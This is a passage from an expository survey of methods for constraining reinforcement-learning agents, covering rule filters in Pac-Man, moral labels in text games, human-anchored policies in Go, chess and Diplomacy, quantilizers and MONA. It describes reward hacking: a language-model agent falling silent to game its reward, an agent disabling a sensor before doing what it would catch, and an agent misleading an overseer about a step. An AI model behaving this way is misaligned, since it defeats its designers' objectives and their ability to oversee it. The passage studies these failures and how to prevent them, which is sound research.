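| points and rule | yes | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 0.021 | 1,200 |

Adding the filter to the free agent lowered its score by 329.5 points. The agent ate 1.626 fewer ghosts per game, which accounts for 325 of those points, and the rest is well within the margin of error. The win rate stayed the same.

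If the designer wanted the agent to clear the maze without eating ghosts, nothing of value was lost. The scores in the last column differ by at most 22 points, which could be chance. The score fell because it still included points for eating ghosts after the designer had forbidden it. If the designer wanted those points and accepted the ban reluctantly, for example because a regulator imposed it, the 325 points are a real loss that no training method can recover.

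One likely reason the late filter did so much damage in the small maze and none here is the size of the maze. On a board of 15 squares the ghost is never far away, while in a larger maze Pac-Man can usually eat food somewhere else. The way the agents learned may also matter. A filter pushes an agent into unusual positions, where an agent that stores a separate estimate for every state has little experience, but one that judges positions by general features, such as the distance to the nearest food, can still choose sensibly.

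Neufeld argues that training on the rule worked better than the late filter in this maze too, because the filtered agent was sometimes trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a difference is weak, because the two agents ate 34 and 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

Hatschka and colleagues repeated the experiment with a filter based on a different kind of logic program. Their Pac-Man won 91.2% of games, averaged 1,217 points and ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games. An earlier version of Neufeld's filter achieved 90.7%, 1,210 points and 43 ghosts. The new filter was clearly faster, at 6.7 seconds against 10.1, but the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also tried a ban with an exception that an agent might learn to exploit.

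### Bans that apply to one ghost only

A narrower ban should reduce performance less, if the agent can tell what the ban covers. Neufeld tested this by permitting Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The agent trained on the new rule still avoided both. Its features included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour, so it could not learn to tell them apart.

When Neufeld gave the agent separate features for the two ghosts, it ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game, and its average score rose from 1,226 to 1,424. With the cruder features, the agent had scored lower because it kept avoiding blue ghosts after the designer had lifted the ban on eating them. In a more complex game, a designer may not notice that an agent has learned a broader rule than intended, because the agent never breaks the intended one.

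Under this narrower ban, an agent with the filter but no training on the rule scored 1,351, 73 points less than the trained agent, mainly because it won fewer games. But it complied more strictly than the trained agent, eating no orange ghosts.

Hatschka and colleagues tested the opposite ban, which protects only the blue ghost. Pac-Man won 90.6% of games with their filter and 94.0% with the earlier one. They suggest the win rate was lower because their version avoids eating a forbidden ghost even when that means losing the game. Differences between training runs could also explain the gap, and they complicate all these comparisons. A thousand test games measure one trained agent precisely, but are little help in predicting how another agent would perform if the researchers repeated the training.

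### Why strict priority made Pac-Man stand still

Neufeld leaves strict priority out of the results for the larger maze because under that method Pac-Man stayed in his starting position, where he had no chance of eating a ghost.

This happens because the agent compares moves by expected violations first and uses the score only to break ties. In the small maze, its estimates were accurate enough that many moves tied at zero expected violations, so the score decided between them. In the larger maze, the estimates were only approximate. If the agent estimates 0.001 expected violations for moving and 0 for staying, it stays, even if moving is worth 1,200 points and the 0.001 is an error.

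A weighted sum is much less sensitive to such errors. With w = 1,000, an error of 0.001 shifts the value of a move by one point. However, the agent will also accept a real risk of the same size.

As a compromise, the designer can set the threshold C to −0.05, for example. The agent then treats all actions with at most 0.05 expected violations as equally good and chooses among them by score. Pac-Man would probably start moving again, but the rule would no longer have absolute priority. The tolerance also applies to each decision separately, so the risk could add up over a game, as it does with a shield that limits only the risk of the current move.

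An agent that stands still obeys the ban, so a designer who checked only for violations would give it a perfect score, even though nobody would want such an agent.

### Does avoiding ghosts make a policy ethical?

The literature often describes these agents in moral terms. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if it collects the smallest possible penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, examine such language and object to applying it to the ghost-avoiding policy of Noothigattu and colleagues. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

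1. Calling an action morally right or wrong presupposes a moral standard, which is separate from the standard of what serves the agent's own goals. An action can be prudent and wrong.
2. In reinforcement learning, the natural way to express a moral standard is a reward function of its own.
3. The ghost-avoiding policy maximises a single learned reward that mixes points for dots and wins with the penalty for eating ghosts.
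4. This reward therefore represents neither morality nor success in the game, and there is no principled basis for calling the policy that maximises it moral.

They acknowledge that Noothigattu and colleagues never use the label for this policy, but think that they imply it.

With the inferred values, the mixture can matter in practice. Eating a ghost carries a penalty of 930 points. Losing carries a penalty of 225 points and forfeits the 53 points for winning and about 3 points for every dot still on the board. In the researchers' maze, which has 97 dots, the policy would lose rather than eat a ghost, even if eating it were the only way to avoid losing. But with more than about 240 dots left, the same reward would favour eating the ghost. The designer never decided on this exception, which follows from the size of the maze and from numbers that a program inferred from noisy games.

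Neufeld's method does better by this standard because it keeps the penalty in a separate function. But if the moral policy is whichever one does best on that function alone, a Pac-Man who never moves is as moral as one who clears the maze without touching a ghost. The agent has to use the game score to choose between them, which strict priority is meant to ensure.

Knoks and Slavkovik also have doubts about strict rankings. They discuss a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks several values in a fixed order and gives each its own reward function. They prefer this to a mixture, but point out that the relative importance of moral considerations usually depends on the situation, which a fixed order cannot represent. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but in other cases keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

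The objection doesn't change the measured behaviour. The agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game whatever label is used, and that is the relevant number for someone who only wants a ban on eating ghosts. The label matters more when people use it to infer how the agent will behave in untested situations.

### Text adventures with moral labels

In Pac-Man, only one act is forbidden, and it is easy to detect. In a text adventure, the player reads about a situation and chooses what to do next, and possible wrong actions range from theft to murder. Whether an action is wrong depends on the story, so the designer has to replace the written rule with a program that evaluates the text.

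Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, assembled 25 such games and labelled every possible state by the morality of what the agent had done. They then used language models with some knowledge of everyday morality as an "artificial conscience" to guide the agent. They report that this made agents behave more morally "without sacrificing performance". That is possible if the harm earns no points. The researchers aimed to prevent wanton harm, and an agent that stops attacking bystanders for no reason loses no points. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, started from the same games to build agents that follow social norms, and they also count harm that agents do to themselves.

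MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, focuses on cases where harmful actions are rewarded. Its more than 572,000 scenarios have labels for deception, killing, stealing and other violations, and for gaining power and reducing other characters' well-being. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the games.

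One agent trained for points alone. Another, which Pan and colleagues had designed, trained with penalties. For this agent, a language model estimates how harmful each action is, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, training lowers the value of the action by a fixed amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if the estimated harm is above the threshold, and Q(s, a) otherwise

Mujtaba and colleagues propose a method that leaves training alone and adjusts the agent's choices afterwards. A classifier, trained on other games, estimates which of the available actions involve a particular violation, such as killing. The agent then picks each action with probability

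π(a) = (1 − α) · P_game(a) + α · P_rule(a)

where P_game comes from the agent trained for points, and P_rule gives high probability to actions that the classifier considers harmless. With α = 0 the classifier has no influence, and with α = 1 it decides alone.

| Agent | Points, as a share of those available | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| random play | 12.0% | 100 |
| trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 |
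| trained with penalties | 27.7% | 106 |
| trained for points only, adjusted afterwards (α = 0.5) | 15.6% | 100 |
| classifier alone (α = 1) | 11.9% | 95 |

Training for points increased violations by 62% over random play, so harmful actions often earn points in these games. Adding penalties during training removed about nine-tenths of that increase, and the agent kept almost nine-tenths of its points advantage over random play. Adjusting the agent after it had trained only for points removed all of the increase but left only a fifth of the advantage. As in the small Pac-Man maze, the rule reduced the score much less when the agent could take it into account while learning.

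The comparison puts the later adjustment at some disadvantage, because each adjusted agent tried to avoid only one kind of violation, while the table averages over all of them. The adjustment often did better than penalties on the violation it targeted. With α = 0.5, it lowered the score for intending harm to 75 and the score for deception to 79, compared with 114 and 98 for the agent trained with penalties. Mujtaba and colleagues point out that their method needs no retraining, so a designer can change the rule immediately.

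The formula does not forbid any action. Suppose the agent trained for points would kill a character with 90% probability, and the classifier assigns that action a probability of only 2%. With α = 0.5, the agent still kills the character 46% of the time. Mixing in a second set of probabilities also makes the agent choose weaker moves at random, which may explain part of the loss in points.

False alarms may also explain some of the lost points. On average, the classifiers detected about 90% of violations and classified about 89% of all examples correctly. The data for killing contains nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones. If the average rates applied to killing, the classifier would flag about 90 real killings and more than 2,000 harmless actions. The agent then loses points by avoiding moves that the rule allows, as it does with an overcautious shield.

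Rules against one kind of harm can also push an agent towards another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more. They think this is because the alternative to violence in these games is often a lie.

The researchers also used the classifiers in reverse, to encourage violations by the agents trained with penalties. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the level of the agents trained for points alone. Penalties teach an agent a preference, which anyone who can adjust its choices afterwards can largely undo.

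In Mujtaba and colleagues' results, the agent trained with penalties lost only 2 percentage points, which may not be a reliable difference with ten playthroughs per agent. These results support a weaker conclusion than their claim that the conflict between reward and ethical behaviour is a necessary trade-off. All of the agents also scored far below the maximum, so the results do not show how many points a very good player would have to give up to avoid harming anyone.

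### Penalties for collisions in a racing game

In motor racing, a rule against collisions conflicts more directly with winning. A driver who avoids every risk of contact will have trouble overtaking, and rivals can push past by driving aggressively. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues presented Sony's racing agent GT Sophy in 2022. It learned to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo from a weighted sum of rewards for progress along the track and overtaking, and penalties for leaving the track and colliding.

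The designers had to set the collision penalties high enough to stop the agent from gaining places by hitting other cars, but not so high that it gave way when it should compete. They had no exact rule to enforce, because human stewards decide who is to blame for a collision and often disagree. The designers therefore penalised some contact even when the agent might not have been at fault, which made the rule in training stricter than the sport's own.

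In July 2021, a team of GT Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best human players by 86 points to 70. After the designers revised the training, the team won the October rematch by 104 to 52. An agent trained with collision penalties can therefore beat top players. The matches don't show how much faster it would have been without the penalties, because no agent trained without them took part. A version that rammed its rivals might have finished first more often, but the designers wanted it to win fairly.

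## Allowing only moves that people might play

A designer can forbid an agent from eating ghosts or hitting other cars, but cannot write such a rule against a harmful move that nobody has thought of. Tapson raised this problem in 2016, after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He argued that a share-trading program might manipulate prices in ways that no human trader knows.

One response is to allow only moves that people might play. The designer trains an anchor policy on records of human games and limits the agent to moves that have a reasonably high probability under this policy. The designer then does not have to foresee each danger. But the agent can no longer play good moves that people would not find, and it can still do harm in familiar ways, such as price manipulation that traders already practise.

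### Move 37

Such a rule would probably have blocked Move 37, which AlphaGo played as Black in the second game of the match. Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to claim territory there. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from the week of the match, the commentator Michael Redmond thought P7 was the more normal reply, because it would support Black's stones in the lower right. AlphaGo instead played what Go players call a shoulder hit, placing its stone at P10, diagonally next to Lee's and one line further from the edge.

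*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a saying that the third line gives territory and the fourth gives influence over the rest of the board. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which is usually too generous. When AlphaGo played one, Redmond at first suspected a transmission error. Lee left his chair and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply.

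Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a page on the program's history, gives the chance of the move as 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, explains on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated this figure as the chance that a human player would choose the move. The figure is therefore a model's estimate, and a model has few examples from which to learn such small probabilities.

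Experts disagree about how much the move contributed to AlphaGo's win. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after the move. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, whose comments appear in Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, blamed the loss on mistakes Lee made in overtime.

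Later analysis supports Move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer program, would have played at the same point after one other exchange of moves. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, observes that the shoulder hit also justified some of AlphaGo's odd earlier moves nearby. A filter that blocked only Move 37 might therefore have left Black with stones that no longer worked together. None of these accounts estimates how much Black would have lost by playing P7 instead, so it is unknown how much forbidding Move 37 would have hurt AlphaGo's performance.

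Two games later, Lee won with his own Move 78, which Google DeepMind also gives odds of 1 in 10,000. A Go position often has more than 200 legal moves, so the chances of such unlikely moves add up. If a model gives 200 of them a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, people should play one of those 200 about 2% of the time. A cutoff at 1 in 1,000 would exclude all of them, including strong moves like Lee's.

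The moves that people might play also change over time. Baker and Fan describe how professionals began to try AlphaGo's early invasion of the corner, which textbooks had described as unsuitable for the opening. An anchor policy trained only on older games would still exclude such moves after people had adopted them.

### Chess programs that searched only plausible moves

Chess programmers had tried a strict version of this idea long before, to save computing time. In 1957 Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM wrote a program that used rules of thumb to pick seven plausible moves in each position. It looked four moves ahead, counting both sides, which gave 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions. With about 35 legal moves per position, a full search would have reached about 1.5 million.

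Omissions add up. If the rules of thumb include the right move 95% of the time, they include all five moves of a five-move combination only 77% of the time. The rules can also leave out the opponent's best reply, the error that made some poker programs in simplified games so easy to exploit.

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote one of the strongest programs of this kind. In 1973 they abandoned the method, and their new program, Chess 4.0, examined every legal move to a certain depth. They later explained that the code for choosing plausible moves was complicated to write and debug, and took up time the program could have spent searching. They also valued the reliability of a full search, which might still evaluate a position wrongly but would not miss a short combination because a rule of thumb had excluded its first move.

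A technique called alpha-beta pruning made the full search practical. It skips a line of play once the program has found that a player has a better option elsewhere, without changing the result. If the program looks at the best moves first, a full search four moves deep has to evaluate only about 2,450 final positions, almost the same as Bernstein's 2,401. A plausible-move program with the same technique would need only about 100, so the full search still took more work, but faster computers could do it.

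Slate and Atkin's programs went on to win most of the American computer championships of the 1970s. Faster hardware and better code contributed, so the titles don't show how much the old restriction had hurt performance. But dropping it made the program more predictable in one respect, because Slate and Atkin now knew which mistakes it could not make. Restricting an agent to human-looking moves doesn't automatically make people more certain about it.

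### What AlphaGo Zero gained without human games

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself. Hassabis recounts that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and trained without human games. DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

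This result exaggerates the benefit of doing without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search. AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent, because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network but began with human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11, a difference of about 360 Elo points.

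A network that predicts human moves more accurately can still be a weaker player. DeepMind trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

Neither experiment tested a rule that restricts an agent to human moves. AlphaGo Master learned human habits but could then abandon them. Still, the results show that much of the strongest play differs from how people play, so a strict rule could lower an advanced Go program's rating by several hundred Elo points.

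### Putting a price on unusual moves

A designer can also charge the agent for unusual moves instead of banning them. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

Here Q(a) is the value of move a, τ(a) is its probability under the anchor policy, and λ sets how much closeness to people matters. The *KL divergence* measures how far the agent's policy is from the anchor:

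KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows when the agent often plays moves to which the anchor gives low probability. It is infinite if the agent ever plays a move to which the anchor gives zero probability.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy:

1. Add a Lagrange multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1.
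2. Set the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero, which gives Q(a) − λ( log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1 ) + μ = 0.
3. Solve for log π(a), which equals log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ plus a constant.

The best policy is therefore

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ )

Suppose a position has only two sensible moves, a rare one that people play with probability 0.0001, the same as Move 37, and a common one that they play with probability 0.9999. The agent prefers the rare move only if its advantage in value exceeds λ · log(0.9999/0.0001), or about 9.2λ. If values are chances of winning and λ is 0.01, the rare move must be better by more than about 9.2 percentage points. A hard cutoff at τ = 0.001 excludes the rare move whatever its value.

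| Advantage of the rare move | Chance that the agent plays it (λ = 0.01) | Average loss with the KL penalty | Loss with the hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.5% | 4.9 points | 5 points |
| 9.2 points | 50% | 4.6 points | 9.2 points |
| 12 points | 94% | 0.7 points | 12 points |
| 15 points | 99.7% | less than 0.1 points | 15 points |

The penalty suppresses small improvements on human play almost as much as the cutoff does, but lets large ones through. Its loss on a single decision cannot exceed λ · log(1/τ(a\*)), where a\* is the best move, while the hard cutoff has no such limit. The penalty's limit holds because an agent that always played a\* would incur exactly this penalty, and the agent's chosen policy must do at least as well.

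The same property is a weakness if the agent overrates a dangerous move, because a large enough error in Q can outweigh any finite penalty. The cutoff would still exclude the move.

### The anchor inside tree search

AlphaZero's search already contains a penalty of this general kind. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the share of visits that the search gives to each move approximately maximises

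Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ_N · KL(τ‖π)

where τ is the network's first guess. In AlphaZero that guess comes from self-play, so it ties the search to people only if the designer trains the network on human games. The weight is

λ_N = c√N / (A + N)

where N is the number of simulations, A the number of legal moves and c a constant. With 30 legal moves and c = 2, the weight is about 0.18 after 50 simulations and 0.02 after 10,000. The longer the program thinks, the less the anchor holds it back. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses the simpler approximation c/√N.

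This KL divergence has the two policies in the opposite order, so the solution is now π(a) = λ_N τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with two moves, the agent prefers the rare move once its advantage exceeds about 2λ_N, instead of 9.2λ. Even a move a thousand times rarer would need an advantage of no more than 2λ_N. This version of the penalty mainly discourages the agent from neglecting common moves.

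A short search can still exclude rare moves, because it ends before trying them. If AlphaZero's formula starts with the same value for both moves, the search does not try the one with τ = 0.0001 until after about 10,000 simulations. With 50 simulations, the anchor would in effect be a hard filter.

### Stronger and more human-like in chess and Go

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues used this search to build programs that play well in a human style. Their chess anchors were Maia networks, which other researchers had trained to imitate players at three skill levels on the website Lichess. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014, all played before AlphaGo's match with Lee. They added a search of 50 simulations and measured how often the program's first choice matched the move a person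 had played.

| Anchor policy | Matches without search | Best result with search | Weakest tie to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| chess, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| chess, rating 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| chess, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The standard error is about 0.1 points, so only the gain at rating 1100 is in doubt. Search helped most with the strongest chess players, probably because they plan further ahead and a network that only imitates their moves cannot reproduce that planning. When Jacob and colleagues let search move too far from the anchor, it matched human moves less often than the imitator alone.

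The programs with search also beat the imitators in more than 85% of games, a lead of at least 300 Elo points. With some settings, they won more than 90% and still predicted people's moves better than the imitators did. So in this range the designer did not have to choose between strong play and human-like play.

These figures show that an agent can improve greatly on imitation while staying close to human play, although both sides picked moves at random according to their probabilities, which gives a pure imitator many chances to blunder. They do not measure how much strength the agent loses because of the anchor, since the opponent was a program without search. The relevant comparison would be with an unrestricted AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level.

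### Diplomacy, where the other players matter

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets in Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. No player can easily win alone, so players form alliances and often break them. Jacob and colleagues studied the version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

Their program, piKL-HedgeBot, gives every player a KL penalty for departing from a human anchor policy. It looks one turn ahead and computes an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing plans once the penalties count. The researchers tested it in 700 games per setting against six copies of the imitator:

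- With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much.
- With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty, and also predicted people about 6% better.

Even the search without a penalty was restricted. Every program chose from at most 30 actions per player, which it sampled from the most likely ones under the human model. So the experiment compared a hard filter alone with the same filter plus a mild penalty.

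Jacob and colleagues also mixed eight programs at random in the same games. PiKL-HedgeBot with λ = 0.001 took 32.9% of the points on average, and the best search without a penalty took 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The pure imitator took only 7.9%.

In chess, a player with a perfect strategy is safe whatever the opponent does. No strategy is safe in this way in Diplomacy, because the best plan depends on which conventions the other players follow. Suppose two allies gain 10 points if they attack in the same season and nothing otherwise. Copies of one program could learn to attack in autumn and do well together. But if human allies attack in spring 90% of the time, that program earns an average of 1 point with them, while one that always attacks in spring earns 9. Playing like people helps because the agent can better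 predict its allies and they can predict the agent.

Research on later and related agents supports this explanation. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player version its style did not fit with the style of agents that had learned from people. In 2022, members of the same group presented Diplodocus, which used a human anchor in both training and search. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

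Meta's agent Cicero, also from 2022, used a similar anchored search and negotiated with people in ordinary language. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. These results show that anchored agents can play very well with people, but they don't isolate the effect of the anchor, because both projects also improved other parts of the system.

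Anchoring a Diplomacy agent to moves that people might play does not make it trustworthy, because good human players betray their allies when it benefits them.

### Quantilizers

Unlike a KL penalty, the *quantilizer* described in Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) limits how much more often than people an agent may take a dangerous action. It ranks the actions by expected value, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks an action at random from that part.

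The guarantee takes two steps to prove:

1. The quantilizer plays only actions from the top part, and scales their probabilities up by 1/q. It therefore never plays an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.
2. The expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability. If no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, neither does the sum.

The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, only that actions drawn from the base distribution cause little harm. If people cause a disaster in 1 game out of 10,000, an agent that chooses its whole plan for the game with q = 0.1 will cause a disaster in at most 1 game out of 1,000.

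Suppose people choose among four moves, and the score overrates the last one, D, because of a bug:

| Move | How often people play it | Value according to the score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50 | 50 |
| B | 30% | 55 | 55 |
| C | 9.9% | 60 | 60 |
| D | 0.1% | 90 | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks C 99% of the time and D 1% of the time. The other methods lead to quite different results:

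| Method | Chance of playing D | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitate people | 0.1% | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 points | 58% | 75.5 | 23.2 |
| maximise the score | 100% | 90 | 0 |

If the bug raised D's apparent value to 200, the quantilizer would still play it only 1% of the time, while the agent with the KL penalty would almost always play it. A larger λ would protect that agent in this example, but to choose it, the designer would have to know roughly how large the error could be.

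The sampling that gives a quantilizer its guarantee also means that it rarely makes an exceptional move. If Move 37 had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and was the best move on the board, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it 1% of the time. For the agent to play it every time, q would have to be 0.0001, and the agent could then cause 10,000 times the harm of the base distribution. The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilizes each move separately. With q = 0.5, the probability of a particular sequence of ten moves can rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

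In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks, including the Atari game Video Pinball. In each task, the score the agent saw differed from the designer's true objective, and quantilization did better than the baselines. In his theoretical analysis, quantilization has the best guaranteed performance if the human examples are good enough and the score overestimates the true result. If the score underestimates it, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee.

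### When the anchor is only a guess about people

In practice, an anchor policy is a model that has learned from a limited number of human examples. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty then gives much less protection than it seems to:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out everything that the person would never do, so it gives such actions some probability.
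2. An agent that maximises reward can seek out those actions and take them far more often.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "do whatever raises the score most".
4. An imitator that favours simple explanations gives simple behaviour an especially high probability.

The proof concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. Suppose the program "act like the person until some unprecedented event, then maximise the score" is 20 bits longer than the program for the person's real behaviour. It then gets 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio. After the event, the agent can switch to maximising the score for a total KL divergence of about log(2²⁰), or 14. With λ = 0.01,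 it loses 0.14 points of reward once and can then ignore human habits permanently.

More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Keeping the agent's KL divergence from the imitator small also doesn't limit its divergence from the person. If the imitator assigns a 1% probability to an action the person never takes, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

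The researchers looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies were. They gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation instead of fixing λ. The agents with a budget of 20 learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used most of the budget, and staying silent afterwards used very little. When another language model compared the transcripts, it preferred the original model to these agents 89% of the time.

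Cohen and colleagues show that switching to another common measure of distance, the total variation distance, makes the problem worse. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of the person. Quantilizers can also fail, because they multiply the imitator's errors. If the imitator gives a 0.1% chance to a disaster that people never cause, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause it 10% of the time.

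The first of two good replies to the argument is that the theorem describes an imitator nobody can build and the language-model experiment tests only part of the argument, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiment, silence was simple, but not because it earned a high reward, so the result does not support step 3.

The second reply is that the danger depends on how wrong the reward can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that a KL penalty fails when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but too common to ignore. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can still improve results, and the language-model rewards that the researchers examined looked light-tailed. In chess or Go, where the reward is winning, an agent that exploits the anchor's uncertainty just plays better than people do. The argument matters most when the score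 and the true objective differ.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor. It uses several models of the person that fit the data and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If three models put a move at 0.1%, 0.01% and 0%, their average is about 0.04%, but the cautious anchor assigns the move zero and so forbids it. As long as one of the models is correct, an agent that stays within a given KL budget of this anchor is also within that budget of the real person.

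The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. These requests become rarer over time. However, nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this anchor for a large model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that their method could limit an agent capable of superhuman play. In an unfamiliar Go position, the person asked for help would choose the move, so the agent would play something like Move 37 only if that person thought of it.

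## When the game score is not what the designer wants

A Go agent restricted to moves people understand plays worse, and this is a real loss because the designer only wants it to win. In a game whose score is a poor measure of what the designer wants, the same restriction can lower the score but give the designer a better result.

Suppose an agent can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Score | True worth to the designer |
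|---|---|---|
| familiar plan | 80 | 80 |
| brilliant new plan | 95 | 95 |
| exploit | 100 | 5 |

An unrestricted optimiser takes the exploit, which scores 100 but is worth only 5 to the designer. If a rule allows only plans that people already understand, the agent takes the familiar plan, which scores 80 and is worth 80 to the designer. The rule therefore lowers the score by 20 but gives the designer a result worth 75 more. The brilliant plan would have been worth 15 more than the familiar one.

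The rule still lowers the best achievable true worth from 95 to 80, because it excludes the best plan. The designer gains anyway, because the unrestricted agent would have maximised the score instead of choosing that plan.

A designer who could tell the two new plans apart would ban only the exploit. Often, though, the designer sees just an unfamiliar plan with a high score. Let p be the probability that this plan is an exploit worth 5, and assume that it is otherwise worth 95. Its expected true worth is

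5p + 95(1 − p) = 95 − 90p

This is below 80 when p is above 15/90, or 1/6. The threshold changes with the damage that the exploit does and with the value of the plan that the agent misses:

| Worth of the brilliant plan | Worth of the exploit | The rule helps if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | 43% |
| 95 | 5 | 17% |
| 95 | −1,000 | 1.4% |
| 200 | 5 | 62% |

The probability p also tends to rise as the agent searches harder. Suppose each new plan that beats the familiar one has an independent 1% chance of being an exploit, and exploits always outscore other plans. If the agent finds five such plans, its top choice is an exploit 5% of the time. This rises to 18% with 20 plans, which is above 1/6, and to 63% with 100. A rule that is too strict for a weak agent may therefore be right for one that searches harder.

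### Hacks that take several steps

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Designers usually respond by patching the reward once they notice the bad behaviour, but this fails when nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues therefore looked for a restriction that does not depend on detecting the hack.

Some hacks take only one step, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating. Others need at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later do what the sensor would have caught. Farquhar and colleagues consider these multi-step hacks much harder to detect. An early step can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations that no person has seen before.

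Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), targets multi-step hacks by changing what the agent maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state s picks the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the total reward expected from there on. With MONA, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

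r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge the step without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent an incentive to influence the current reward and the overseer's forecast, but no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, so MONA does not protect against single-step hacks.

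### An agent that writes its own tests

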